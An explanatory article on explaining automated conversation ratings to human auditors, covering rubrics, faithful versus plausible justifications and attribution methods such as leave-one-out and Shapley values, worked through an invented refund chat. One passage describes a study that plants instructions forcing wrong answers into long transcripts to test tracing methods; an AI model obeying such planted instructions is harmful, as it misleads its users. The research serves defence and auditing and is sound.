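# Explaining automated conversation ratings to human auditors

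## What is an automated conversation rating, and what does an auditor need to know about it?

An automated conversation rating is a score that software gives to a conversation. The conversation may be a customer-service chat, a sales call that a speech recogniser has turned into text, or the log of a test in which someone tried to get an AI system to misbehave. Companies use such ratings to coach and reward staff. AI developers use them to pick out, from thousands of test logs, the ones a person ought to read. Somewhere down the line a human being has to accept the score, correct it or overrule it; call that person the auditor. (Some tools for testing AI systems give the name "auditor" to the AI model that does the probing. Here that model is the probing agent.)

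An auditor who sees only "6 out of 10" can do little except accept the score or rate the whole conversation again. So vendors and researchers offer explanations, such as highlighted messages, a score for each criterion, a written reason, or a statement of what would have changed the result. These give the auditor different kinds of information, and an explanation can read well and still be wrong about how the score was produced. Much of the research concerns ratings of single answers or pairs of answers. Conversations are harder because the meaning of one message often depends on an earlier one, so results about single answers may not apply to them.

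### The parts of a rating

A rater is any automated system that scores a conversation. Its main input is the transcript, which shows the messages in order and identifies the speaker of each. The input usually includes other information too. A contact centre may add a header with the agent's role, length of service or past scores, and a test log may include the AI system's instructions and a record of what it did in other software. Any of this information can influence the score, even if nobody intended it to.

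The rater also works from a rubric, a written scoring guide whose individual items are called criteria. The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs, and says an evaluator should be able to check each criterion on its own and get the same result each time. The paper sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgement ("rate this service from 1 to 10"). An analytic rubric asks for a separate score on each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and courtesy. An atomic rubric asks for a yes-or-no answer on each criterion. The choice of rubric may help or hinder the auditor more than any explanation added afterwards. An auditor can check a "no" to "did the agent confirm the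 customer's identity?" against the transcript, but a 6 for service doesn't identify anything specific to check.

When a rubric has several criteria, the rating has a score for each and usually an overall score, which can be computed from the others. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) does this for support conversations handled by an AI agent. Its rater returns a verdict on whether the agent completed the task, a yes or no on whether the agent claimed actions that never took place, and five ratings from 1 to 5: workflow adherence, tool use, compliance with guardrails, communication quality and efficiency. A fixed rule then turns these into a pass or a fail. A conversation passes if the agent completed the task (or rightly handed it over, or rightly recognised that it was out of scope), workflow adherence is at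 least 4, and the agent claimed no invented actions.

An auditor who knows that rule can name exactly which verdicts produced a fail. Four of the five ratings play no part in the rule, so an agent can score 1 for communication and still pass. An auditor who sees a 1 for communication next to a fail and concludes that the low score caused the fail has misread the rating.

The alternative is to ask the rater for the overall score directly, in which case nothing guarantees that it follows from the criterion scores.

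Many ratings come with a justification, the text a rater writes to support its score. In contact centres, this often consists of coaching notes on strengths and areas for improvement. A justification is an output, like the score, and not a log of the computation behind the score, though words such as "because" make it easy to mistake for one.

### Three kinds of rater

A trained classifier is a model that developers fit to conversations people have already labelled. For a new conversation, it returns a label from a fixed list, such as "complaint resolved", and usually a probability for each label. It doesn't write any text, so someone has to explain its ratings by probing the model from outside or examining its internals.

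An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a transcript against a rubric. Because it produces text, it can return almost anything, including a number, a score for each criterion, a preference between two conversations, quotations, or a justification. It needs no labelled conversations, so a company can change the scoring by editing a sentence in the prompt.

When a language model rates conversations, the rater an auditor has to understand is the model together with everything in its prompt. In *Probing the Depths of Language Models' Contact-Center Knowledge for Quality Assurance*, Ingle, Sachdeva and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on contact-center quality assurance and used the more knowledgeable ones to write evaluation plans for smaller ones. This improved macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class of answer equal weight, by up to 18.95% on an in-house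 dataset. An auditor who has the rubric but not the plan has only part of what guided the smaller model.

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that it gives the preferred answer a higher number. It outputs only this number, with no criteria or text. The number usually has no fixed scale, because this kind of training uses only the difference between two numbers. A score of 6 therefore does not mean 6 out of 10, and it means little without the scores the same model gives other texts. Chen and colleagues object that both reward models and holistic LLM judges often reduce many-sided judgements to a coarse signal. Developers mainly use reward models to train AI systems, so an auditor is more likely to encounter one there than in a contact centre.

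In 2026 several companies released what they call decision models. These take a question and a list of allowed answers in plain language, as an LLM judge does, and return one answer with a probability for each option, as a classifier does. Laskar and colleagues compared nine of them with thirteen text-generating models. On yes-or-no questions about the quality of a call, the best models of either type matched the stored label about 88% of the time. For three of the decision models, answers given a probability of at least 0.9 matched the label 91 to 96% of the time on these questions and similar ones about required procedures.

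A probability like that can help an auditor decide which calls to check first, but it doesn't show which part of a call led to the "no".

### Where auditors meet these ratings

Contact centres have long had people listen to calls and fill in a scoring sheet, a practice known as quality assurance. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that human evaluators typically review under 5% of calls. A language model can review all of them. In the systems the paper describes, the model answers rubric questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?", gives each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100, and writes the coaching notes. The commercial models that Laskar and colleagues tried cost only $0.09 to $1.73 per 1,000 requests at November 2026 list prices.

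Mayilvaghanan and colleagues point out that the scores influence pay, promotion and careers. An agent who loses a bonus over a low score may well appeal, and the auditor then has to explain the grounds for the score. Both research groups work for companies in this business (Observe.AI and Dialpad), so they have real calls to study but also an interest in the product.

The second setting is the review of AI test transcripts. A developer or an outside evaluator has an AI system talk to a human tester, a simulated customer or a probing agent. A rater then searches the transcripts for failures such as a broken rule, a false claim or help with something harmful. The support conversations with AI agents in Laskar and colleagues' work are a mild commercial example. Their rater received much more than a header and a chat: it had the agent's instructions, the company's policies, the messages and the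 log of the agent's actions. Nobody's wages depend on these scores, but the rater may miss a failure that then reaches users. Some review tools attach quotations from the transcript to their claims so that a person can check them quickly.

### The refund chat

The refund chat is an invented conversation of six messages with the header "Agent: trainee". In message M1 the customer reports a double charge. In M2 the agent checks the customer's identity, and in M3 the customer says this is the third contact about it. The agent answers in M4, "our refund policy is on the website". The customer asks again in M5, and the agent issues the refund in M6.

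An LLM judge rates a conversation 6 out of 10. The accompanying explanation is that the agent verified identity and solved the problem but showed little empathy.

Most people would accept that justification, since M4 is a poor reply to someone on a third attempt and M6 does put things right. But the judge was also given the header, which isn't mentioned in the justification. Perhaps the word "trainee" raised the score, and the same chat without it would have got a 5. Perhaps it lowered the score; Mayilvaghanan and colleagues varied details including the agent's role to test whether contact-centre scores changed. Or perhaps M3 lowered the score, because the judge counted two earlier failures against an agent who may have had no part in them. The justification would be equally plausible in each of these cases.

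### What the auditor can ask

There are at least five things an auditor might want to know about that 6:

- Which messages mattered? M4 may have pulled the score down and M6 pushed it up.
- Which criteria mattered? The judge mentions identity, resolution and empathy. It gives no weights, and something it left out may have counted too.
- What would have changed the score? An apology in M4, say, or a header without the word "trainee".
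- Is the stated reason the real one?
- Is the score right?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. If the auditor learns that M4 lowered the score, the reason may have been that the reply was cold, or that the judge treated it as a refusal to pay, which is a matter of resolution, not empathy. Similarly, learning that an apology in M4 would have raised the score to 8 doesn't establish whether the agent deserved a 6 for the actual conversation.

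An auditor could in principle check whether the score is right without examining the rater, by reading the chat and applying the rubric. The other questions are about the rater itself. In practice, the reference labels used to check scores are often unreliable. The labels behind the 88% figure came from company records, and nobody had documented how they were produced, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the labels. For the conversations with AI agents, Laskar and colleagues compared each rater with two stronger language models. Across all their judging tasks, those two models agreed with each other at only 0.62, on a combined measure where 1 would be perfect agreement.

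### Faithful, plausible and right

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the score. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

The judge's remark about empathy is plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on facts about the judge that are not in the refund chat. The remark is faithful if the judge took points off because M4 was cold. It is unfaithful if the judge took them off because of the header and would also have given the warmest trainee a 6, even though the agent did show little empathy. An auditor can check the agent's lack of empathy against M4, but cannot confirm from the transcript that it is why the score is 6. A justification can also be partly faithful, if it includes one real cause but omits a bigger one.

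A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong score. Suppose the company requires two proofs of identity and the agent in M2 asked for only one. The judge gave credit for the check and reported this. Its explanation is faithful, but the score is too high. Or suppose the judge wrote that it deducted two points because the agent is a trainee. If that was the real reason, the explanation is faithful, and any auditor would see that the score should not stand. Faithful explanations are arguably most useful in cases like this because they reveal the mistake, whereas a plausible but unfaithful explanation would make the wrong score seem justified.

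The reverse happens too. A 6 may be what a careful human would have given, even though the judge's written reason had nothing to do with the score. The auditor can let that score stand, but has no grounds to expect the next one to be right by luck too.

Explaining why one conversation got its rating, such as why the refund chat got a 6, also differs from explaining what tends to raise or lower a rater's scores over many conversations. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues studied general behavior by running 18 language models over 3,000 real transcripts, altering details that should be irrelevant, and counting how often answers flipped between yes and no. If a rater changed its answer in one call out of ten when the agent's role changed, a manager deciding whether to keep it would want to know, but an auditor still couldn't tell from that figure whether the refund chat was one of those calls. Even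 a perfect explanation of the refund chat's rating wouldn't show how the rater behaves elsewhere, since that rating may have been a fluke.

When a person is being rated, the law can also require an explanation of the individual rating. In case C-203/22, about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that whoever makes such a decision must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand and challenge the result (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" for people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date given in the Future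 of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. However, the amending regulation on EUR-Lex delays the rules that classify employment systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear what a scored employee can claim before then.

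## Which messages moved the score?

An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each part of the rater's input, showing how much that part raised or lowered the score. For the refund chat, the numbers might be +1 for the identity check, −2 for pointing to the website and +4 for the refund. Different methods can give different numbers for the same chat even when the arithmetic is correct, so an auditor needs to know which method produced the highlights on the screen.

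The easiest methods to follow delete parts of the conversation and run the rater again. Suppose someone takes the refund chat, leaves the header and the customer's messages in place, and deletes the agent's messages in every possible combination. The judge gives these (invented) scores:

| Agent messages kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| M2 (identity check) | 3 |
| M4 ("on the website") | 1 |
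| M6 (refund) | 7 |
| M2 and M4 | 2 |
| M2 and M6 | 8 |
| M4 and M6 | 5 |
| M2, M4 and M6 | 6 |

### Tokens, sentences or messages

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Methods that examine a model's internals usually produce a number for every token, and a list of several hundred numbers is hard to use. An auditor wants to know which messages affected the score, so someone has to combine the numbers for the tokens in each message.

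*Attribution and Alignment* (2023), a study of dialogue models, adds up the token scores in each utterance and gives the speaker labels ("A:", "B:") a separate total. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) scores whole sentences and gives each message the score of its strongest sentence. Adding up scores tends to favour long messages, and an apology and a refusal in the same message may cancel out, while using the strongest sentence ignores the rest of the message. Deletion methods avoid having to combine scores because they can remove a whole message at once, but they also give a single net figure for a message with parts that raised the score and parts that lowered it.

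### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one message, scores the conversation again and subtracts the new score from the old one. The full refund chat scores 6. It scores 5 without M2, so M2 receives 6 − 5 = 1. It scores 8 without M4, so M4 receives −2, and 2 without M6, so M6 receives 4.

The method requires permission to run the rater on edited transcripts, but not access to its internals. It takes one run for the complete conversation and one for each agent message, which makes four runs here and 21 for a chat with 20 agent messages.

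Most research on attribution in language models explains generated text, which has no score to subtract, so it measures the probability of the words the model wrote. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability once the information from one token is removed, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The sign can mislead when this method is applied to a judge's "6". Deleting M4 moves the score to 8, which makes "6" less likely, so M4 gets a positive number even though it lowered the rating. That number correctly explains why the judge wrote "6" and not something else, but an auditor who wants to know what raised or lowered the rating should measure the score itself. If the judge reveals a probability for each possible score, the average weighted by those probabilities is better still,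 because it registers changes too small to alter the final digit.

### The Shapley value

The three leave-one-out numbers add up to 3, but the agent's messages together took the score from 2 to 6, a difference of 4. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members, always accounts for the full difference. It measures what a message adds to every possible combination of the others and takes a weighted average:

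φ(i) = Σ  ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

n is the number of messages, S runs over every combination of messages that leaves out message i, |S| is the number of messages in S, and v(S) is the score the rater gives when only the messages in S remain. With these weights, the sum equals the average change in score when message i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the messages one at a time.

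M4 can be added to four combinations of the other messages. It lowers the score from 2 to 1 on its own, from 3 to 2 when M2 is already present, from 7 to 5 when M6 is present, and from 8 to 6 when both are present. Weighting these changes by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives M4 a value of −1/3 − 1/6 − 2/6 − 2/3 = −1.5. The same calculation gives M2 a value of 1 and M6 a value of 4.5, and the three values add up to 4.

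The two methods disagree because M4 and M6 interact. The cold reply lowers the score by one point when there is no refund and by two when there is one. The refund raises the score by five points without the cold reply and by four with it. The score therefore loses an extra point when both messages are present. Leave-one-out removes each message in turn from the complete conversation, so it counts that point against both M4 and M6. The Shapley value splits it between them.

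Leave-one-out is still the better method if the auditor wants to know what score the chat would get without M4, because it gives the exact answer, 8. Subtracting the Shapley value of −1.5 from 6 gives 7.5, a score that no version of the chat received.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) highlights three guarantees that make the Shapley value attractive. The numbers add up to the whole difference (efficiency), two messages that contribute equally to every combination get equal numbers (symmetry), and a message that never changes the score gets zero (the null-player property). The function v can be any score, including an LLM judge's. *MaxShapley* (2025), for example, compares its own method with a full Shapley calculation in which v is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well each subset of sources answers a question.

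Exact Shapley values need a score for every combination of messages, which means 8 runs for three messages but 1,048,576 for twenty. In practice, people estimate the values by adding the messages in, say, 50 random orders and averaging each message's effect on the score. This takes about 1,000 runs for twenty messages.

### Why 6 and not what?

Every attribution explains the difference between the actual score and some other score, called the baseline. The refund chat scored 6, and its baseline is 2, the score with all the agent's messages deleted. The Shapley values above attribute most of this difference to the refund.

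An auditor who expected a better score may be asking why the chat got 6 and not 8. The version with only M2 and M6 scores 8, and it differs from the real chat only in leaving out M4. Compared with that version, M4 contributes −2, and M2 and M6 contribute nothing because they appear in both. The refund is therefore the main reason the chat scored as high as 6, but it doesn't explain why the chat fell short of 8. A coach probably wants the answer about M4, while a manager wondering how a chat with such a dismissive reply got as much as 6 wants the answer about M6.

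The baseline also determines which effects the attributions cannot show. The header "Agent: trainee" appears in all eight versions of the chat. If it raised or lowered all eight scores equally, its effect is part of the baseline score of 2 and won't appear in any of the three attributions. To find out, someone has to treat the header as a fourth removable item, which doubles the number of combinations to 16. The same applies to M3, where the customer mentions the earlier contacts. If a screen highlights only the agent's messages, auditors may conclude that the header had no influence, even though nobody has tested it.

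A language model given an empty prompt still produces an answer, so Naudot and colleagues measure from that answer instead of assuming the empty baseline scores zero.

### Fitting a simple formula

LIME, a method from 2016, scores a sample of edited inputs and then fits a simple formula that predicts the scores. For the refund chat the formula would be

score ≈ b + w₂z₂ + w₄z₄ + w₆z₆

where each z is 1 if the message is present and 0 if it isn't. The fitted weights are the attributions. An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight scores gives weights of 1, −1.5 and 4.5 and a starting value b of 2.25. The weights match the Shapley values here because these messages interact only in pairs, which won't be true of every conversation. The formula predicts 6.25 for the complete chat and misses each of the eight scores by 0.25. It has no way to express that M4 does more damage when M6 is present.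 A tool that reports this error along with the weights lets the auditor see how much the formula has simplified.

The advantage is that nobody needs to score every combination. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the idea to text that a language model has generated from a document. Their method has four steps:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences, giving every combination the same chance.
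2. Measure how probable the original response is with the remaining sentences.
3. Convert the probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
4. Fit the formula with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many of the weights to zero.

In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 deletions were enough for a document of 98 sentences. So few are enough only when few sentences matter, which they found to be typical when a model summarises an article or answers a question from it. An overall rating of a service call could depend a little on many messages. Lasso might then set small but real influences to zero, and the auditor would see, for example, only two messages highlighted when twelve had affected the rating.

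ContextCite needs the probability of the response, which some commercial services don't provide. If the rater returns a number, an auditor can use that number instead. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used LIME and SHAP (a family of Shapley approximations) to estimate how much each token in an answer contributed to the score from a reward model. They treated these estimates as noisy and used them to train a language model.

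A particular choice of weights in the regression makes the fitted formula approach the Shapley values. This variant, KernelSHAP, gives most weight to combinations that keep almost nothing or almost everything. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it on simulated dialogues, with one speaker's utterances as the removable parts and at most 200 combinations per dialogue. It had language models continue each shortened transcript to an ending, twice, and scored the finished dialogues instead of the shortened transcripts. The results therefore measure how much an utterance improves the prospects for the rest of the conversation. That is useful for training a negotiator, but an auditor checking a finished chat needs to know how each message affected the score it already has.

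### Gradients and attention

Someone who has the rater's weights can avoid deleting anything. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient describes how the output would change if those numbers changed very slightly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, used this on an LLM judge that answers "True" or "False" to a rubric criterion. They computed the gradient of the verdict's log-probability for every token in the answer under judgement, and multiplied it by the token's embedding:

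b(t) = g(t) · e(t)

The sum of these products approximates the difference between the log-probability for the actual text and the log-probability with every embedding in the text set to zero. The zero embeddings are therefore a baseline too, though they don't correspond to any possible conversation. The approximation is rough because it takes a slope that holds for tiny changes and extends it all the way to zero. But it takes little compute, since one backward pass through the judge gives the numbers for every token on one criterion, however many messages there are.

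The evidence for the method comes from a training experiment, in which a small model that learned from these token rewards scored 3.8 points higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, than one trained with the strongest competing method. This supports using the numbers in training, but the experiment didn't check whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that moved the verdict. Zhang and colleagues also rescale the numbers to be all positive, which would give a message like M4 a small credit instead of a deduction. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a similar gradient score whose sign does show whether a token raised or lowered the reward, but training went better when the method used only the score's size. An auditor should ask for the original signed numbers.

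Attention weights take even less extra computation, because the model already produces them. They determine how much each attention head, a component of the language model, draws on each earlier token. A common shortcut is to average them over all heads and present the result as each token's importance. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows why this is unreliable. When a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head concentrated on the three distances in the match report, but an average would also include two heads that concentrated on text that seemed unrelated.

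Their remedy, AT2, learns how much weight to give each attention head. It deletes random parts of many training texts, records how the model's output changes, and finds the coefficients that best predict those changes. It can then explain a new text without further deletions. AT2 performed about as well as methods that delete text afresh for every example. But it was tested on question answering and summarization, and each model used as a rater would need its own coefficients.

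| Method | Access to the rater | Runs for 3 messages | Runs for 20 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | can run it on edited transcripts | 4 | 21 |
| Exact Shapley value | can run it on edited transcripts | 8 | 1,048,576 |
| LIME, ContextCite | the same; ContextCite also needs probabilities | up to 8 | user's choice, often dozens or hundreds |
| Gradient | model weights | 1, plus a backward pass | 1, plus a backward pass |
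| Averaged attention | attention weights | 1 | 1 |
| AT2 | attention weights, and deletions on training texts beforehand | 1 | 1 |

Another method is to ask a language model which messages mattered. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) prompts a model to rate each utterance's importance from 0 to 10. This needs only one run, but the result is a separate judgment of the conversation and doesn't measure anything about the rater that produced the score.

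### Long transcripts

Logs of AI tests can run to tens of thousands of words. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared methods on inputs of that size, including meeting transcripts that averaged 10,614 words. They planted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in each transcript, then divided the transcript into 100-word passages. Each method tried to trace the wrong answer from Llama 3.1 8B back to the passages that contained the instruction. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contained it.

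| Method | Precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| Asking the model to cite passages | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.98 | 4.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.19 | 181.5 |
| Shapley value, 5 random orders | 0.79 | 417.9 |
| LIME/ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.90 | 362.4 |
| TracLLM | 0.98 | 358.8 |

TracLLM saves time by searching in groups. It divides the passages into a few large groups, computes a Shapley value for each, keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits those in half and repeats until single passages remain. The number of runs then grows with the logarithm of the number of passages.

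In the third row, giving the model one passage at a time was as precise as TracLLM and about ninety times faster. This works because a planted command is effective on its own, but messages in a conversation usually aren't. M6 alone is a refund with no complaint before it, so a judge's score for it would show little about its part in the real chat.

Wang and colleagues were looking for text that produced an output, but an auditor also cares about messages that lowered a score, and searching in groups can miss these. If M4 and M6 fall into the same group, the group's value is +3, which hides the message worth −1.5. If a different group scores higher, the search discards both messages. A search for ratings would at least have to split groups whose overall value is small.

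*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) first identifies the influential components of an AI agent's record, then deletes individual sentences only within those components. This narrower search may suit test logs better.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. This predictor looks up similar passages in the context and takes a vote among the tokens that follow them to predict the next token of the response. The number of steps needed to compute its exact Shapley values grows with the square of the number of tokens, rather than exponentially. The method suits answers that copy a name, date or figure from a document, but not ratings, because a judge can write "6" about a transcript that contains no 6, and then no token can vote for it. Even if a 6 did appear, the Shapley values would explain the substitute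 predictor, not the judge.

### Following influence through earlier turns

All these methods treat the conversation as a set of separate parts, but later messages often restate or combine earlier ones. Tang and colleagues describe an airline's AI agent that told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim rests on the customer's mention of a health problem and on a booking record that the agent had retrieved with the customer's ID. The agent had combined these facts in an intermediate message. A single pass of attribution gave its highest score to the notice that the booking was cancelled, which contains nothing about insurance. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse.

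Their method, Tokengeist, applies attribution repeatedly. It finds up to three earlier turns that best account for the claim, then looks for the turns behind each one the agent wrote, and so on for up to eight steps. It stops at the customer's messages and the system's instructions. When it reaches a result from another piece of software, it continues from the message that requested the result.

The tests of Tokengeist used a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations with tool-using agents, with four small open-weight models doing the attribution. In the airline and retail conversations, two attention-based methods found an average of 18% of the original sources in a single pass, and 87% when Tokengeist applied them repeatedly. For claims that depended on a chain of earlier turns, the F1 score for recovering the correct links, which combines precision and recall, rose from under 35%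 to 70%. Claims with several sources remained harder, with a rise from 23% to 52%. Even a scorer that compared only the similarity of texts, without using model internals, went from finding 39.8% of sources to 76.5%. The improvement therefore seems to come from the repeated tracing, whichever scorer handles the individual steps.

These numbers measure agreement with reference answers that language models produced. Three authors reviewed the answers for 100 claims, and people settled about 1% of cases in which the models disagreed. GPT-4.1 had written the airline and retail conversations, but other models did the attribution, so the results there show where the information for a claim could be found, not necessarily what GPT-4.1 used. When Tang and colleagues had the attributing models rewrite the agent's turns, tracing still beat a single pass.

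Tokengeist explains statements and does not trace any ratings, but its approach could still help an auditor. Suppose leave-one-out shows that an AI agent lost points for a false claim about a refund. Tracing the claim back might reveal that the agent repeated an error in the company's database, in which case the database needs correcting rather than the agent's wording.

Attribution can mislead when an LLM judge writes notes before giving a score. Much of the transcript's influence passes through the notes, so if they stay fixed during the test, attribution may assign nearly all of the influence to them. AT2 can already attribute a model's final answer to its written "thoughts", and a further step could attribute the notes to the messages. The simpler solution is to rerun the judge from the beginning after each deletion, so that it writes new notes.

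### When deletion misleads

Deleting a message often leaves a conversation that no one would have. Without M4 in the refund chat, the customer describes the problem in M3 and asks again in M5 with no reply in between. The judge may lower the score because the agent seems to have ignored the customer, which would make M4 look less harmful than it was. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention in *ContextCite* that a placeholder could replace the deleted text. "Agent message removed" would at least show that the agent replied. Feng and colleagues delete the other speaker's response along with the utterance, so M5 would go with M4. That reads more naturally, but M4's attribution then includes the effect of the customer having to ask twice. Each remedy changes the baseline, and an auditor can compare two attributions only if both used the same baseline.

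Repetition causes a different problem. Suppose an agent apologises twice and either apology is enough to raise the score from 4 to 6. Deleting one leaves the other, so leave-one-out gives both zero, and the auditor concludes that apologies didn't matter. This is why leave-one-out did so badly on the five planted instructions. The Shapley value gives each apology 1, because it also includes the combination in which neither is present. Wang and colleagues average only the largest fifth or so of a passage's effects, so that combinations in which a duplicate was present don't dilute its number, but the numbers no longer add up to the difference in score. *MaxShapley* uses a language model to filter out repeated points before dividing the credit, which works as long as the model detects the repetition.

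No form of deletion can highlight something the agent failed to do. The judge criticized the agent for showing little empathy, but an apology is missing from all eight versions of the chat, and any penalty that applies to all of them is hidden in the baseline of 2. Some of the penalty may show up at M4, where an apology would have been natural, but the auditor can't tell it apart from a penalty for the words M4 does contain. The auditor can test for the missing apology's effect by adding one and scoring the chat again, which is a counterfactual edit.

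Finally, an LLM judge may give the same text different scores on different runs. Naudot and colleagues worked out how this affects the Shapley guarantees. The calculation adds the score for each combination for some messages and subtracts it for others, and the total is right only if these cancel. If the judge gives the version with only M6 an 8 in the calculation for M6 but a 7 in the calculations for M2 and M4, the three values add up to about 4.33 instead of 4.

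If someone stores the first score for each combination and reuses it, all three guarantees hold, and the refund chat needs 8 runs instead of 24. If the judge scores afresh every time, efficiency fails, but symmetry and the null-player property still hold. Leave-one-out also satisfies those two. Naudot and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating Shapley values within a small window that slides along the conversation, but this compromise keeps only the null-player property. With a window of two messages, the three messages in the refund chat get values of 1, −1.75 and 4.5, which add up to 3.75.

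These guarantees are weaker than they sound because they apply to the measured scores. A message that truly has no effect gets zero only if every measured difference is zero, which usually won't happen with a variable judge. Stored scores can also make the judge look steadier than it is, as Naudot and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest running the judge several times on each combination and averaging the scores, which reduces the noise but doesn't restore efficiency if each calculation draws new runs. Storing and reusing the averages would reduce the noise and restore efficiency.

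If the judge's score for a fixed text has a standard deviation of one point, and its errors are independent from run to run, a leave-one-out number based on two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than M2's effect. A Shapley value from one stored run per combination has a lower standard deviation, about 0.75, because it averages over more runs. Using ten runs per version reduces the leave-one-out figure to about 0.45 but requires 40 runs. M4's −2 would then be clearly distinguishable from noise, while M2's +1 would be only a little more than twice its standard deviation.

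## Which criteria moved the score?

If a published formula turns criterion scores into an overall score, anyone can calculate what each criterion contributed. Suppose the judge gives the refund chat 10 out of 10 for identity, 2 for empathy and 9 for resolution, and the company's weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The overall score is

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.1

Many prompts instead ask the judge to choose an overall score as well as score each criterion. For the refund chat, the criterion scores are 10, 2 and 9, and the judge's overall score is 6. An auditor who sees all four numbers on one screen will probably read the criterion scores as a breakdown of the overall score, but they may not be.

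### What the formula settles

| Criterion | Score | Weight | Points earned | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Empathy | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Resolution | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 7.1 | 2.9 |

As with messages, each criterion's contribution depends on the baseline. Resolution contributed most when measured from zero, but empathy accounts for 2.4 of the 2.9 points missing from a perfect 10, which is probably what a coach wants to know. Unlike the baseline, the other criteria's scores don't affect a criterion's contribution, because the total is a weighted sum. One more point for empathy adds 0.3 whatever the other scores are, so leave-one-out and the Shapley value give the same contributions once the baseline is fixed.

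A formula with cut-offs is just as exact, but a change in a criterion's score affects the result only if it crosses a cut-off. Under the pass rule that Laskar and colleagues used for AI support agents, workflow adherence must be at least 4. Raising it from 4 to 5 doesn't change the result, but lowering it from 4 to 3 turns a pass into a fail.

Neither kind of formula explains the criterion scores themselves. If empathy got a 2, the header could have influenced that score as easily as it could an overall score. The methods for messages can also be applied to each criterion separately. If deleting M4 raised empathy from 2 to 6 and left the other two scores unchanged, then M4 had lowered the weighted score by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points.

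A student can check that an essay's criterion scores add up to its total without learning that another judge might have scored it much lower. The essay score on Brazil's school-leaving exam, the ENEM, is the sum of five competency scores, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges scored the same 977 practice essays on those competencies. The average totals of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points out of 1,000, or about 44 points per competency, which is more than a full step on each. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average total by 133 points. Despite these differences, all 12 judges' totals had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

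### What the gap of 1.1 can mean

The difference between 7.1 and 6 isn't necessarily a mistake. The weights come from the company, and the judge may never have received them. If the judge in effect gives empathy a weight of 0.46 and resolution 0.34, the same three scores produce almost exactly 6.

Perhaps the judge doesn't average at all. Many human supervisors would refuse to give more than 6 to an agent who had been dismissive, however well the rest of the chat went. Or the score may reflect something no criterion covers, such as the word "trainee" or the two earlier contacts the customer mentions in M3.

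Chance is another possibility. If every score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.2. A gap of 1.1 on a single run would then be unremarkable. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.4, and a gap that stayed at 1.1 would need some other explanation. (Rounding can explain very little here, because 7.1 rounds to 7.)

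The auditor can't tell from repeated runs which of the other explanations is right, because one chat gives only one equation, which many different sets of weights satisfy. Estimating how the judge arrives at its overall scores requires its ratings of many conversations.

### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced a measure for this called schematic adherence. It is the share of the variance in a judge's overall scores that a regression on the same judge's criterion scores can explain. The simplest version fits a linear model,

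o = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + bₖcₖ + e

where o is the overall score, each c is a criterion score, each b is a fitted weight and e is whatever remains. A polynomial model adds terms such as b₁₁c₁² and b₁₂c₁c₂. These allow the effect of one criterion to depend on another, so they can approximate a judge that punishes coldness more when the resolution was good. The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

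where ô is the model's prediction for each item and ō is the average overall score. A value of 1 means that the fitted formula reproduces every overall score, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average each time.
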